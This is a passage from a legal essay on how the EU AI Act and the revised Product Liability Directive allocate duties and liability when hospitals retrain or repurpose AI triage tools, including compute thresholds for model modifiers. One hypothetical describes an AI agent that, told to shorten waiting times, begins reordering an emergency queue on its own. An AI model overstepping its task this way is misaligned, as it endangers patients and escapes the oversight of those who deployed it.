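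It also has to help the new provider. Article 25(2) requires close cooperation, and since the July 2026 amendment it lists what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

Shortly before the amendment took effect, Schnurr asked for guidance on which documents and what access a new provider could expect, and the list provides part of it. The duty remains subject to trade secrets and intellectual property, but it could still be valuable in case C. With test access and a list of failure modes, the hospital could have compared the original and retrained versions on the same patients before relying on either, and after the accident it would have known whether the original made the same mistake.

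Cooperation works only if the original provider knows that it is needed. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require a modifier to notify the original provider. A software company may therefore not know that it has been released from its duties for a hospital's version, or that it owes the hospital assistance. The hospital has a reason to get in touch, because it can hardly complete the assessment alone, but it will not do so if it does not realise that it has become a provider.

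An initial provider does not have to cooperate or hand over documentation if it has made clear that its product "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This exemption suits a company that sells a general assistant and forbids its use in recruitment or medicine. It does not seem to help the triage company, whose product was high-risk from the start and so could not be "changed into" a high-risk system.

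The amended sentence is flawed because it begins "This paragraph shall not apply", and the paragraph also contains the release from provider status. Read literally, the sentence would mean that a company that prohibited high-risk use remained the provider after a customer ignored the prohibition, while a company that allowed such use was released. The legislators can hardly have wanted this, and the rest of the sentence refers only to cooperation and documentation. The sensible reading is that a clear prohibition ends the duty to help but leaves the release in place.

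Even on that reading, the exemption weakens the case for moving the duties to the hospital, because that case assumes the hospital can perform them. A hospital that has put a general-purpose system to medical use needs more help from the system's maker than one that has adjusted an assessed product, yet it is legally entitled to less. One can reply that a company should not have to support a use it expressly ruled out, and that otherwise customers could force any software firm into the high-risk regime by misusing its product. It is unsettled how clear the prohibition must be. Schnurr asks what form it should take, where it should appear, and whether the provider must back it with technical safeguards. He also points out that suppliers' separate duty to make written agreements with high-risk providers has no equivalent exemption, so the same company might owe assistance under that rule.

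### Whether a hospital can do the provider's work

Hospitals are poorly equipped to be providers. In case C, the data team would have to document a model that another company trained on data the team has never seen. The hospital would usually also have to satisfy a notified body. If a duty moves to a party that cannot perform it, that party is in breach and the system still isn't assessed.

The hospital would not have to redo all of the original provider's work. According to the Blue Guide, as Schnurr describes it, a party that modifies a product need not repeat tests or write new documents for aspects that the modification does not affect. The hospital would have to show how the retrained tool performs on its patients, but could reuse the description of an unchanged interface if the original provider supplies it. It could also ask the software company to do the retraining, in which case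 the company would remain the provider.

A defender of the view would add that a hospital that cannot assess a retrained tool has a good reason not to use one. This is persuasive for case B, where doctors can go back to deciding on discharge without the score. It is less persuasive for case C, where the hospital retrained the tool because it fitted older patients poorly. If the cost of an assessment stops the retraining, those patients are left with the worse version. The rule makes people responsible for the changes they make to a system, but puts no comparable pressure on those who leave a badly fitting system as it is.

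High costs also encourage parties to arrange their affairs so that the duties fall on others. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision", conduct that complies with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and expect some firms to avoid the more heavily regulated roles in the Act. One of their historical examples is Chrysler, which imported a vehicle as a passenger car to escape a tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so that it would count as a light truck under milder environmental rules. A hospital could similarly describe retraining as calibration, or ask staff to apply a new threshold by hand so that the software never changes. Under the narrow reading of case B, the second tactic would keep the hospital from becoming a provider, but it would still have duties under Article 26. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoidance of the Act has been documented so far.

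### Uses that nobody decided on

The view is most convincing when somebody decided to change the use, but in case D there may have been no such decision. Staff began typing symptoms into a chatbot, the answers were useful, and the practice spread.

Schnurr describes a similar gradual change of use at a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. Its HR staff start using the assistant to summarise CVs, though they still rank candidates themselves. Some later have it compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. At a university, teachers use such a system to draft exam questions and model answers, then grade by hand. It is unclear whether either organisation has modified the system's purpose. If a small change is enough, a great many employers become providers of high-risk systems, even though the Act reserves its strictest duties for a limited set of uses.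 The Act also allows a provider to classify an Annex III system as not high-risk if it only performs a preparatory task. This exemption may cover a CV summary, but it fits case D poorly, because the staff there follow the chatbot's advice on whom to see first.

Whether the hospital in case D is the provider then depends on what the chatbot company has said about its product. If the company clearly and consistently ruled out medical triage, the chatbot was not high-risk when the hospital acquired it. By using it for triage, the hospital has arguably modified its purpose under Article 25(1)(c) and become the provider of a high-risk system that nobody has assessed. The hospital must then carry out the provider's duties without the company's help, because the company is exempt from cooperating.

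If the company presented the chatbot as suitable for anything, the provider's duties could stay with the company. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the chatbot's intended purpose would include high-risk uses, so it would already have been a high-risk system. Article 25(1)(c) covers only systems that have "not been classified as high-risk", so the company would be the provider, in breach because it never assessed its product, and the hospital would be a deployer. However, the article is unclear about whose classification counts. The company would presumably reply that it never classified the chatbot as high-risk, so Article 25(1)(c) does apply to the hospital.

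It is still unclear when the acts of individual employees become the hospital's own. The fairest test is probably whether managers knew about them. A single nurse who consults a chatbot on a busy night has not changed what the hospital uses it for, but managers who learn that the whole department does so and allow it to continue have in effect adopted the use. Article 25 does not set out this test, and unless the test also covered what managers should have known, it would reward those who avoid finding out. Schnurr asks the Commission to address gradual changes in use that result from the everyday actions of staff.

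AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, may enter a high-risk use on their own. Suppose the hospital gives an agent access to its patient records and asks it to shorten waiting times, and the agent begins to reorder the emergency queue. Neither the hospital nor the agent's provider meant it to do triage. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) ill-suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour rather than from a decision to deploy them for it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue more generally in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries at deployment, fairly stable risks, and roles that divide neatly between human actors, and that these assumptions become brittle when a system acts and adapts autonomously.

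The idea of responsibility for a chosen use can be stretched to cover part of this, because the hospital chose to give the agent access to the queue, which made the reordering possible. But the hospital may not have known that the agent would treat the queue as something it could change, a matter of design that the provider understands better. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in information between model providers, system providers and deployers. This weakens the argument from knowledge, one of the main reasons for placing the duties on the deployer.

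Responsibility can also be hard to assign when every party stays within its own limits. Schnurr imagines a hospital with four assessed systems from different vendors. The first scores patients' risk before surgery. A second uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to monitor patients for deterioration on the ward. A fourth uses the ward system's output to help manage beds and discharges. The first system's vendor updates it on a larger and more recent population, as its assessment allowed, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward system's alarm thresholds are based on the old scores. It may now receive inputs outside the range its vendor tested, so it could miss patients it would have flagged before.

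No vendor has made a substantial modification, and the hospital has not changed how it uses any of the systems. The best argument under this view is that the hospital is responsible because it chose to connect them. The hospital is the only party that could see all four, but it did not cause the update and may not have known that the ward system depended on the old scale.

The European Commission has promised separate guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain and on substantial modification, both listed in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. It planned to produce the value-chain guidelines during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). In May 2026 it was still preparing them, and said they would explain in more detail when each of the three routes in Article 25(1) applies. They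 do not appear to have come out by early December. The Commission's summary of the national representatives' meeting on 18 November, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), does not mention them.

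## The view that the maker stays liable for uses it could foresee

The AI Act's rules on changing roles provide no compensation for a patient who waited too long in the queue. Compensation in the EU is instead based largely on the view that a product's maker should pay for the harm a defect causes in any use the maker could have foreseen, including some uses it advised against.

The argument for this view starts with the victim. The child in case A did not choose the triage tool, and the child's parents never saw its instructions and may not know that software set the order of the queue. The software company and the hospital chose to do business with each other and could negotiate over the risks, but the family had no part in those negotiations.

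The company can also prevent many accidents more cheaply than its customers can. Staff already enter the patient's age into the triage tool, so a short check in the code could stop it from scoring anyone under 18 in every hospital. Without the check, each hospital has to train its staff not to enter children, and repeat the training whenever the staff change. A company that expects to pay for predictable mistakes has a reason to add the check. It can insure against the remaining accidents and add the premium to its price, which spreads the loss across several hundred hospitals instead of leaving it with one family.

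A document such as a manual also should not end the provider's liability to patients on its own, because the provider would then be deciding how much it owes to people who never agreed to what the document says.

The main advocates of this view are the EU's legislators, who built it into the 1985 directive on defective products and kept it in the revised Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). In recital 2 of the text prepared for signature, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), they call liability without fault "the sole means of adequately addressing the problem of fair apportionment of risk" in modern production. That goes too far, because in recital 11 they mention other ways to compensate people, such as national health systems and insurance schemes. Their other reasons in the recitals are more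 modest and more persuasive. Manufacturers know much more than victims about how a product works, and a consumer should not lose compensation because a third party also behaved badly.

### Software as a product

The directive applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. The published text originally had 9 December, and a correction changed it in May 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's alert *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Under the original wording, neither the old rules nor the new ones would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The 1985 rules continue for older products, so the cases below assume that the triage tool and the chatbot first reached the market after 8 December 2026. If a manufacturer substantially modifies an older tool through a software update, the tool counts as newly released at that moment, according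 to recital 40.

Article 4 lists software among the products covered. Lawyers had disagreed about this under the old rules, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post for small Austrian software businesses. Under recital 13, software is covered whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as a subscription service, and providers of AI systems should count as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own commercial product is still liable for the software's defects.

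Recital 13 also excludes information from the definition of a product, so a dangerous mistake in an e-book does not make its publisher liable under the directive. This matters for case D, because a chatbot company could argue that its bad advice was information too. But the patient's complaint is probably better understood as one about the program that produced the advice, and the recital describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". No court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

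The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and loss of private property or data. It does not cover discrimination.

### When a foreseeable use reveals a defect

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. According to recital 30, the standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a particular patient's expectations do not count, nor does a hospital's willingness to accept more risk.

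An error does not in itself make a tool defective. A triage tool that finds 90 per cent of infected patients misses one in ten, and nobody is entitled to expect one that misses none. The patient has to show that, in a foreseeable use, the tool was less safe than the public was entitled to expect. High error rates on children would be good evidence of that if the tool accepted children's data without a warning.

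The directive also covers some misuse, though less clearly. The European Commission's 2022 proposal required courts to consider the "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse" of a product, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*. The adopted article mentions only use, but the legislators moved misuse to recital 31, where foreseeable use includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. This limit excludes reckless or bizarre misuse. The AI Act's concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse is similar, but its definition contains no explicit test of whether the behaviour was unreasonable.

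Recital 46's account of foreseeable use, in a passage about obvious malfunctions, covers use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a hospital that ignores the provider's instructions will breach the Act. The triage company could then argue that the hospital's use was unlawful and so not foreseeable. A court should be slow to accept this, because the patient did nothing unlawful and the argument would use a rule meant to protect patients from careless hospitals to reduce patients' compensation. "Lawful" makes better sense as excluding crimes, such as deliberately using a product as a weapon.

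Warnings count as part of a product's presentation, but according to recital 31 they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

Article 7 also covers two situations that don't fit well into the AI Act's division of roles. First, courts must consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If an AI agent begins to reorder an emergency queue that nobody asked it to touch, a harmed patient's claim does not depend on whether anyone chose that purpose. Second, courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products connected to the product. In Schnurr's example of four linked hospital systems, the vendor of the ward monitor could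 hardly claim that it never expected the upstream vendor to update the scores its alarms relied on.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

Under Articles 4 and 8, the manufacturer is whoever develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts its own name on it. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer of the whole product built the component in or agreed to its inclusion. The patient could therefore sue both the triage company and a firm that supplied a language model inside the tool. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, the company that stored and shipped the product. A distributor is liable only if it fails to name one of these parties, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request.

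Article 8(2) also treats as a manufacturer anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service. In case C the hospital retrained the tool only for its own wards, so whether the hospital counts as a manufacturer depends on how several of these terms are defined.

The modification must be substantial. Article 4(18) uses the threshold from product-safety law where that law has one, so the AI Act's definition largely determines whether a modification is substantial here as well. That definition probably covers the retraining in case C.

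The modification must also fall outside the original manufacturer's control, which the hospital might dispute. Control includes modifications that the manufacturer authorises or consents to, and the triage company did neither. However, the definition also mentions the ability to supply updates, and under recital 19 a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as that ability lasts. The triage company can presumably still send updates, so the hospital could argue that its changes to the tool were within the company's control. This argument should fail, because the definition deals separately with modifications by third parties and requires authorisation or consent for them. The hospital's reading would also mean that Article 8(2) applied to almost no one who alters connected software. If the company had sold the tool with a retraining function and encouraged hospitals to use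 it, it would have authorised the retraining and would be liable for any defect the retraining introduced.

The last condition is that the hospital has put the retrained tool into service, since it supplied the tool to nobody else. "Putting into service" means the first use of a product in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, when the product has not been placed on the market before. The hospital could object that the software company had already sold the tool, but the mention of putting into service in Article 8(2) makes sense only if a modified product counts as a new one. A substantial modification, by definition, happens after a product has reached the market or gone into service, so otherwise nobody who modified a product could ever put it into service. The EU's legislators describe a substantially modified product as new in recital 39, and in recital 40 they add that a product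 substantially modified through software goes into service when the modification is made.

Public funding does not exempt a hospital from liability as a manufacturer, because under recital 26, products made for a publicly funded service count as part of a commercial activity. The definition of a manufacturer also expressly includes someone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital that substantially retrains a tool for its own wards without the maker's consent therefore becomes a manufacturer and is liable to patients without proof of fault.

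### What the patient must prove

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. Without access to the software, a patient would still struggle to show why it gave a low score. Article 9 therefore allows a patient who has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible to ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. Under recital 42, the defendant may have to create new documents by compiling what it holds. Such an order could give the patient's lawyer the triage company's test logs and risk file.

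Rebuttable presumptions in Article 10 also help the patient. The court must presume a defect if the defendant does not disclose the evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use. A breach of medical-device rules can already trigger this presumption, but a breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements can do so only once those requirements apply. If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

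Another presumption is likely to matter most for AI. If technical complexity, for example, makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Under Recital 48, machine learning is one source of such complexity, and the claimant need not explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make proof harder. The manufacturer can contest every element, so the patient's burden of proof becomes lighter but does not pass entirely to the manufacturer.

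Article 9 covers disclosure by the parties to the lawsuit, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the hospital's conduct matters but the patient sues only the software company, the hospital's staffing records and chat logs may be harder to get than the company's test results.

### The defences and the fault of others

Article 11 lists the defences, which the manufacturer must prove. It can avoid liability by showing that it never placed the product on the market, or that the defect probably arose after release. The second defence does not cover defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates that are still within its control. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect results from complying with a legal requirement, but the law must have required the dangerous feature itself, so passing an assessment is not enough. A component maker has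 a defence if the defect results from the design of the finished product or the instructions it received.

Under the "development risk" defence, a manufacturer avoids liability if no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific knowledge available. The defence would not help the manufacturer in case A, because doctors have long known that children's normal heart rates differ from adults'. It could apply to an AI failure that no researcher had yet found a way to detect.

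Anyone who becomes a manufacturer by modifying a product has a separate defence if the harm relates to a part the modification did not affect. This defence works well for a machine with a new motor and old brakes. But fine-tuning can change every parameter in a model, so it is unclear what counts as an unaffected part.

The remaining provisions prevent contracts or other people's conduct from reducing the patient's compensation. Under Article 12, several manufacturers liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. Under Article 13, a third party's act, such as the hospital's departure from the instructions, does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce it. Under Article 15, neither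 a contract nor national law can limit or cap a manufacturer's liability to the victim.

A hospital that only uses a product is not on the directive's list of liable parties. The patient has to sue it under national law, usually on the basis of fault, and cannot rely on the directive's disclosure rules or presumptions in that claim. Article 2 preserves such claims, so the patient can sue the maker and the hospital together.

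### The patient's claims in the four cases

In the paediatric version of case A, the child has a good claim against the software company. Use on children was foreseeable in departments that treat all ages, the danger was well known, and a simple age check would have prevented the harm. The claim would be much weaker if the company had built the check and a nurse had entered 18 as the age of an eight-year-old. The hospital is also likely to be liable for ignoring an explicit limit.

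The version without the nurse is harder to decide. The patient was an adult, within the population the company tested, and received a wrong score of the kind an acceptable tool sometimes gives. The company could foresee that a short-staffed department would skip the review, but a court would have to decide whether the public may expect the software to prevent this, for instance by holding each score until someone confirms it. If a confirmation step would have cost little to build and the error rate was dangerous without it, the tool was probably defective. Otherwise the patient would have to prove that the hospital was at fault.

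Among the cases where nobody altered the tool, Case B gives the weakest claim against the company, because doctors normally make a separate judgement before sending someone home. The misuse may still have been foreseeable, for example if the screen labelled low scores "safe" or if other hospitals had reported the same practice. Without such evidence, the company can reasonably say that its tool was safe for every use it should have expected, and the patient's main claim is against the hospital.

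In case C, the hospital is a manufacturer of the retrained tool and is strictly liable if that tool is defective. It will want to show that the original gave the same low score, so it should have kept a copy to test. Even then, it would have to persuade the court that the error lay in a part its retraining had not affected. The company can argue that the defect probably arose later, or that it never released this version. If the flaw was already in the version it sold, the patient may have a claim against both, and each would be liable for the full amount. Claims normally expire ten years after a product's release, but a substantial modification starts a new period. If the company released the tool in 2027 and the hospital retrained it in 2035, a patient injured in 2038 would be too late to sue the company but could still sue the hospital.

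In case D, the chatbot company is a manufacturer even though it has no certificate and never offered its product for triage. It can foresee that people will ask a chatbot about symptoms. It is harder to say how safe the public may expect a general assistant to be when a hospital relies on it to rank emergency patients. A company that advertised medical skill would face higher expectations than one whose product told staff to use an approved triage method. The hospital has changed no software, so it probably is not a manufacturer, even if the AI Act makes it a provider because it changed the chatbot's purpose. Januschewsky reaches a similar conclusion about a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, but thinks the adviser remains liable for mistakes under the existing rules. A hospital that built its own triage assistant on top of the chatbot would be a manufacturer, because it would have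 developed a product for its own use.

### €600,000 of damage

Suppose the child in case A suffers €600,000 of damage, and a court finds that the tool was defective because it scored children without any warning, and that the hospital was careless because it ignored the age limit. Under Article 13, the child can recover the full €600,000 from the software company, with no deduction for the hospital's share.

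The company can then claim part of the money back from the hospital. Article 14 provides for recourse against other parties liable under the directive. The hospital is only a user, so the claim against it depends on national rules. If a national court set the hospital's share at 60 per cent, the hospital would owe the company €360,000 and the company would bear the remaining €240,000. The table shows what happens if the circumstances change.

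| Circumstances | Child receives | Company finally bears | Hospital finally bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital pays its 60% share | €600,000 | €240,000 | €360,000 |
| Hospital can pay only €100,000 | €600,000 | €500,000 | €100,000 |
| National law allows no claim against the hospital | €600,000 | €600,000 | €0 |
| Hospital validly agreed to reimburse the company in full | €600,000 | €0 | €600,000 |
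| Tool was not defective, but the hospital was careless | €600,000, from the hospital | €0 | €600,000 |

The child receives the same amount in every row, but in the last one the family has no claim under the directive and has to prove carelessness. In the other rows, the company bears the risk that the hospital cannot pay. The contract in the fourth row is compatible with Article 15 because it moves the cost between two businesses without limiting what the child can claim.

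### Whether this makes makers insurers of every misuse

Software companies can object that this view makes them pay when a hospital departs from clear instructions. Business groups have raised related concerns. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* says the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests in Brussels, has called for official guidance on the presumptions of defect and causation. At a roundtable in March 2026, business leaders and lawyers warned that uneven national laws could increase litigation.

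A manufacturer is not liable for every harm, because it pays only if its product was defective, whereas an insurer pays whenever a covered loss occurs. The use must also have been foreseeable and not unreasonable. A company can largely remove its liability for a predictable mistake through sensible design, such as an age check, which is a very small burden compared with an injury to a child.

A rough calculation shows that the objection still has some force. Suppose 500 hospitals use the triage tool, and 100 of them use it to score children against the instructions, which causes one accident costing €600,000 every two years. If the company adds the average cost of €300,000 a year to its price, every hospital pays €600 a year. The 400 hospitals that follow the instructions then pay €240,000 a year for accidents that only the other 100 cause. If the company recovers 60 per cent from the hospitals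 at fault, its own cost falls to €120,000 a year, and the 400 careful hospitals pay €96,000 of that. Recourse therefore reduces the unfairness but does not remove it, and it works only if the company wins its claims and the hospitals at fault can pay them.

The objection is strongest for general-purpose products. The triage company can anticipate a handful of misuses and block most of them, while a chatbot company can foresee thousands, many of which it can't block without also stopping legitimate use. Courts could reasonably expect less of a chatbot in any one specialised task, but the European Union's article on defects contains no rule for deciding how much less.

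### Which countries had new laws in place

All 27 member states had to bring the directive into force through national laws by 9 December 2026. By August, according to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve more had published drafts: Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

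According to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, the Bundestag passed Germany's act in October, and the act applies from 9 December and is the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. At least four states therefore had a law in place days before the deadline. Austria was not among them. Its justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, Januschewsky found.

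The national laws will also differ, even though the directive mostly forbids states to depart from it. Finland's draft has no development risk defence, while Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands and several others keep it, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a law-firm survey updated in August 2026. An AI company whose product failed in a way nobody could have detected might therefore owe compensation in Finland but not in Germany. The directive allows that difference. Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish drafts also use less demanding wording for when proof counts as excessively difficult, which the directive does not expressly allow.

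In a state that has not passed a law implementing the directive, a patient cannot rely on it directly against a private software company, because directives bind states. The court has to apply existing national law and read it in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. A patient injured by a triage tool there could therefore face the old dispute over whether software is a product.

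## The view that each party answers for what it changed

The AI Act can move all of a provider's duties to a hospital that retrains a tool, and the Product Liability Directive can make the tool's maker pay a patient's whole loss. A third view divides responsibility, so that each party answers for the part it built, altered or chose.

The case for this view rests on how companies now build AI products. In a variant of case D, a software firm fine-tunes the language model behind the chatbot on emergency records, adds an interface for nurses and sells the result to hospitals as a triage assistant. The chatbot company chose the original training data, the software firm chose the emergency records, and the hospital decides which patients the assistant scores and whether a nurse checks the result. If the assistant rates chest pain as less urgent in women than in men, any of these choices could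 be the cause, and the party that made the choice is usually the one that can correct it.

The number of modified models strengthens the argument. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosted more than 900,000, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023. No model company could examine every modified version, and a small firm could not repeat all the tests on the model it started from. Under this view, the model company tests the original once and those who modify it test their changes.

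Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, call this "federated compliance". They treat every output of a modified model as the joint product of the original developer and the customiser, whose share grows the more it changes the model. The developer would test the model on standard benchmarks and publish the results, and the customiser would test its version in the setting where people will use it. A Chinese court reasoned similarly in the AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues describe.

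### Separate duties for models and systems

The AI Act comes closest to this view in its rules on general-purpose models, which apply to a model separately from any system that contains it. In the triage assistant example, the chatbot company has a model provider's duties and the software firm has a system provider's.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models these rules cover. The main indicator is training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations) used to train the model. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that exceeds this figure but can only transcribe speech is too narrow to count. The original triage tool is also too narrow, so case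 C falls under the high-risk rules alone.

Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must document the model's training and testing for the authorities, inform companies that want to build the model into their own systems, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Annex XII sets the minimum information those companies must receive, which should help them understand the model well enough to integrate it and meet their own obligations. The software firm would need this information to write the risk file for its triage assistant.

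Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the model poses no systemic risk. The legislators reasoned that such a model is already transparent, because its parameters, architecture and usage information must be public. A firm that builds on an open model can therefore inspect and alter every parameter, but nobody has to give it the documentation that a paying customer of a closed model would receive.

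Providers of the most capable models have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can add others to this category.

Under Recital 109, a party that becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by modifying it should have duties only for the modification. It can add information about its changes and new training data to the existing documentation, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. Article 25 sets no such limit for a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system.

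The Commission's guidelines depart from the principle in two situations. First, a modifier that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, and the guidelines do not limit those duties to its changes. Second, if a developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider, although it did not train the model.

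### The one-third line

The Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a model provider. The European Commission's guidelines require a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their "indicative criterion" is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission promises to assess each case individually, but it will base its enforcement on them. The Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. The guidelines could still cover a dangerous modification that used little compute, but the FAQ appears to exclude it.

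A modifier may not know how much compute the original model took, for example because the developer has not disclosed it. If the modifier cannot estimate it either, the cutoff becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10²⁵ for a systemic-risk model and 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

| Compute used to train the original | Systemic risk presumed | Line if the modifier knows the figure | Line if it cannot know or estimate it |
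|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10²⁴ | No | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

In these examples, the fallback threshold is 3 to 90 times lower than the real one, so a developer that keeps its compute figure secret exposes its customers to provider duties sooner.

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a fine-tuning run of 10²¹ is ten thousand times too small to count. The Commission reasons that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. For a given model, a run's share of the compute therefore roughly matches its share of the data. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion words, a run of 10²¹ operations would correspond to about 500 million words, or a million patient records of 500 words each. To reach the threshold, the software firm would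 need ten billion such records.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". But larger modifications are plausible. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the initial phase may have taken 40 per cent of the total compute for OpenAI's o1 model. If a separate firm had done that training on someone else's base model, it would have used two-thirds as much compute as the base model (40 ÷ 60), well above the threshold.

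It is also unclear whether the compute used in successive modifications is added together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, advises modifiers to keep a running total in case it is. The question hardly matters to a firm that repeats the 10²¹ run every month, since it would need more than 800 years to reach 10²⁵, but a firm that uses 10²⁴ operations a month would exceed that threshold in the eleventh month.

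The Commission relaxed the rule between the draft of April 2025 and the final text of July. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the draft set the threshold for a modifier to become a provider at around 3 × 10²¹ operations, about a tenth of the lower fallback figure in the final guidelines. Hacker and Holweg describe a further rule in the draft, under which a modifier would also become a provider if its work took the combined compute past 10²⁵. They welcomed this rule because it would stop companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting a model's development between several firms. The section on modifiers in the final text omits it. A firm that adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, but it stays below the final threshold because it has added only 22 per cent of the original compute.

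### Sorting modifications by risk

The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the techniques studied for improving a finished model raised its benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 1 per cent is 3 × 10²³, about 3 per cent of the threshold.

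Compute is a worse guide to safety, because experiments have found that even brief fine-tuning can make a model behave dangerously in unexpected ways. Some modifications use no training compute. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a two-part test, "compute and consequence scanning". A modifier becomes a provider if it crosses the one-third threshold, or if a structured review finds that the modification brings major new risks. They borrow the review from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a product can fail and ranks them by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The table shows their conclusions on the main kinds of modification.

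| Modification | What it changes | Hacker and Holweg's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions (system prompt) | Text that guides the model's answers | Minor, unless it tells the model to produce, say, hate speech |
| Retrieval of documents | Material the system looks up before answering | Minor, unless the material is extremely dangerous |
| Light fine-tuning | Parameters, slightly | Minor, unless the review finds a major risk |
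| Fine-tuning on biased or risky data | Parameters | Substantial, even with little compute |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Parameters, to favour answers that raters prefer | Substantial |
| Disabling safeguards through the parameters | What the model refuses to do | Substantial |
| Distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one | Everything, since it creates a separate model | A new model |

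Hacker and Holweg also propose a middle category of duties, because at present a modifier is either a provider or has no model-related duties. A party that makes a substantial modification would have to evaluate its risks, in proportion to the change, before release. A party that makes a minor modification would only have to review the consequences internally and document them. They would put this into a legal act of the Commission, or into detailed guidance if that proves impossible.

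The test is better than the compute line at catching deliberate or obvious dangers, such as a firm training a chatbot on hate speech. It is much weaker against the unexpected changes that Hacker and Holweg give as a reason for rejecting a pure compute rule, because a review of the training data finds only the risks that a careful person can anticipate. If the software firm's emergency records look harmless, the review will classify the fine-tuning as minor, and the firm can skip the testing that might have revealed a change in behaviour. The firm also does the review itself, and a finding of major risk would cost it money.

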